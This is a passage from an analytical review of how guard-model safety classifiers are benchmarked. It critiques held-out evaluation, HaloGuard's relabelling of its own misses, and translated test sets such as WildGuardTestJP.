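Two other models did much better after the same training. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 90.5 to 66.1 and ShieldGemma-9B from 90.9 to 65.6, no more than expected from the change in share. So the training data can't be the whole reason for Qwen3Guard's collapse. Fine-tuning may have damaged an ability Qwen3Guard already had. Without fine-tuning, the strict 8B version scores about 69 on each of the two held-out datasets under their original labels. This is only weak evidence, because GuardZoo's labels are different and the paper doesn't test the original model on the held-out conversations.

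The paper's system, RouteGuard, sends each conversation to one or more small classifiers, each specialising in one type of harm. It scored 66.3 on the held-out sources, level with Llama Guard 3, but was better at identifying the category of harm. The choice of starting model mattered more than the routing for telling safe conversations from unsafe ones.

A random split of the nine sources would not have revealed any of this. Holding out a source leaves less training data for the experiment, but the final classifier can still train on all nine.

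### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

A classifier can also score low because the test set's labels are wrong. HaloGuard's builders reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with the labels of public English benchmarks. They judged the label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the classifier wrong in 648 (45.6%), and classed the other 41 as controversial. Correcting the labels they considered wrong raised the smaller model's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3 and lowered its miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

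The report doesn't say who the reviewers were, how many there were, whether they were people or models, or whether they could see the classifier's answer. They judged each case by HaloGuard's own constitution, not the policy of the benchmark it came from. Astroware, the startup behind HaloGuard, works mainly on guard models, so it benefits from a lower miss rate.

Despite that interest, the reviewers did not always side with their classifier. They blamed the benchmark for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms, so the report accepts that nearly all the false alarms are real. Some of the published examples are also convincing. Few people would call a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" or a plan for world domination harmful.

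But a more permissive policy would produce the same lopsided result even if the benchmarks had no labelling errors. If HaloGuard's constitution allows more than the benchmarks do, reviewers who apply it will excuse most misses and confirm most false alarms. Another published example is a request in Portuguese for ways to "stalk" Facebook photos. The reviewers called it safe because looking at public photos is legal, but a benchmark whose policy covers harassment could reasonably label it harmful.

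The size of the claim is plausible. For 77% of a 9.5% miss rate to be due to wrong benchmark labels, about 7% of the benchmarks' "harmful" labels would have to be wrong under HaloGuard's policy. That is well within the range of disagreement that other relabelling projects have found.

The corrected scores are harder to accept, because the reviewers checked only items where the classifier disagreed with the label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the classifier makes the same mistake on 30 of them. A review of its apparent failures can find only the other 20, so the 30 shared mistakes still count as successes and every correction raises the score. The report calls its corrected figures a conservative lower bound because the review covered only some of the failures and left controversial cases as errors, but this reasoning doesn't account for the shared mistakes. A fairer review would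 mix a random sample of agreements with the failures, hide the classifier's answers, and use outside reviewers. It would also correct the rival models' scores, since some of their misses must be on the same mislabelled items.

Published scores are also sometimes inconsistent. The HaloGuard report lists the larger model's miss rate as 7.7% in one table and 9.6% in another. It also lists Qwen3Guard-4B's ToxicChat score as 69.5, while the page for Astroware's *Halo4B guard alpha v1*, an earlier guard model, lists it as 81.9. The second figure is close to Qwen3Guard's score in loose mode, so the two scores probably come from different settings. This 12-point difference is larger than most of the leads over rival models that guard-model papers report.

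### Translated test sets

Most public benchmarks are in English, so people building classifiers for other languages often translate them. The translated test set keeps the original labels and the same share of harmful texts. If a classifier scores lower on the translated set, the difference must come from the language or the translation.

Yu and colleagues had three annotators check 500 of their translated prompts for changes in meaning or in safety-relevant intent. The annotators found serious distortion in 8 prompts (1.6%), and the average kappa between them was 0.92. Mistranslation is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between models. But CHILLGuard still has an advantage, because the builders used the same translation model, opus-mt-en-zh, on the English posts in its training data. CHILLGuard was therefore trained on text with this model's typical phrasing, and most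 of its rivals presumably were not.

Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues, in *WildGuardTestJP* (2026), took more trouble over the translation itself. They translated the 1,725 prompt-response pairs of WildGuardTest into Japanese:

1. They chose Seed-X-PPO-7B as the translator because it didn't refuse harmful text. It translated each item, criticised its own translation and then revised it.
2. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the results and rejected 71 prompts and 111 responses.
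3. Three models, the first of them gpt-oss-120b itself, retranslated the rejected items in turn, and the researchers used a new version if the grader called it entirely correct.
4. For nine prompts and two responses, no model produced an acceptable version, so the first translation stayed.

Seven people then labelled 200 of the translated items. Their labels matched the original English ones on 79.5% of prompts and 87.5% of responses. Kavumba and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60 for prompts, compared with 0.50 among the annotators of the English original, and conclude that the translation preserved what annotators need.

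That conclusion is plausible, but the check can't separate bad translations from bad labels. One in five prompt labels didn't match, and some of those labels were probably doubtful in English too, as the students found when they relabelled borderline WildGuardMix prompts. A control group labelling the same 200 items in English, under the same instructions, would show how much of the mismatch came from translation.

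The best classifiers match the labels more often than the human raters did. PolyGuard-Qwen and one of the researchers' own models both have an F1 of 88.5 on the Japanese prompts. If about half the prompts are harmful, they match the labels on roughly 88% of them, compared with 79.5% for the human raters. At this level, a further gain may show only that a classifier has learned the original annotators' conventions more exactly.

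Kavumba and colleagues trained their two models on WildGuard's training data, translated by the same procedure as the test set. They take the models' high scores as a sign that the translation is good. High scores do rule out gibberish, but if the translator always softens a certain kind of threat, it will do so in both the training and test data, and the scores won't drop.

The test is more informative about classifiers that had little exposure to Japanese. The original WildGuard model scores 88.9 on the English prompts and 77.3 on the Japanese ones. Both versions have the same items, labels and share of harmful prompts, so the 11.6-point drop is a fairly good measure of how much worse the model performs in Japanese, apart from any translation errors.

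HaloGuard's builders make a stronger claim for the translated test they used, PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17 languages. They describe it as outside their training distribution because it shares no English source with their training data. However, PolyGuardPrompts comes largely from WildGuardMix, and the HaloGuard report lists 49,550 WildGuard records among the examples whose style its generator copied. The builders say they used only training portions, so the test prompts themselves should be new to the classifier, but the prompts' style and subjects are less likely to be new.

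Even a perfectly translated test set covers only the harms that English speakers thought to include. WildGuardTest has no equivalent of a Chinese prompt that hides an insult in a homophone, or a Japanese prompt that relies on an allusion. CHILLGuardTest does include such prompts, but most of them were generated by a model. A small set of prompts that people wrote in the target language and labelled without a model's help would test for these harms better than either.
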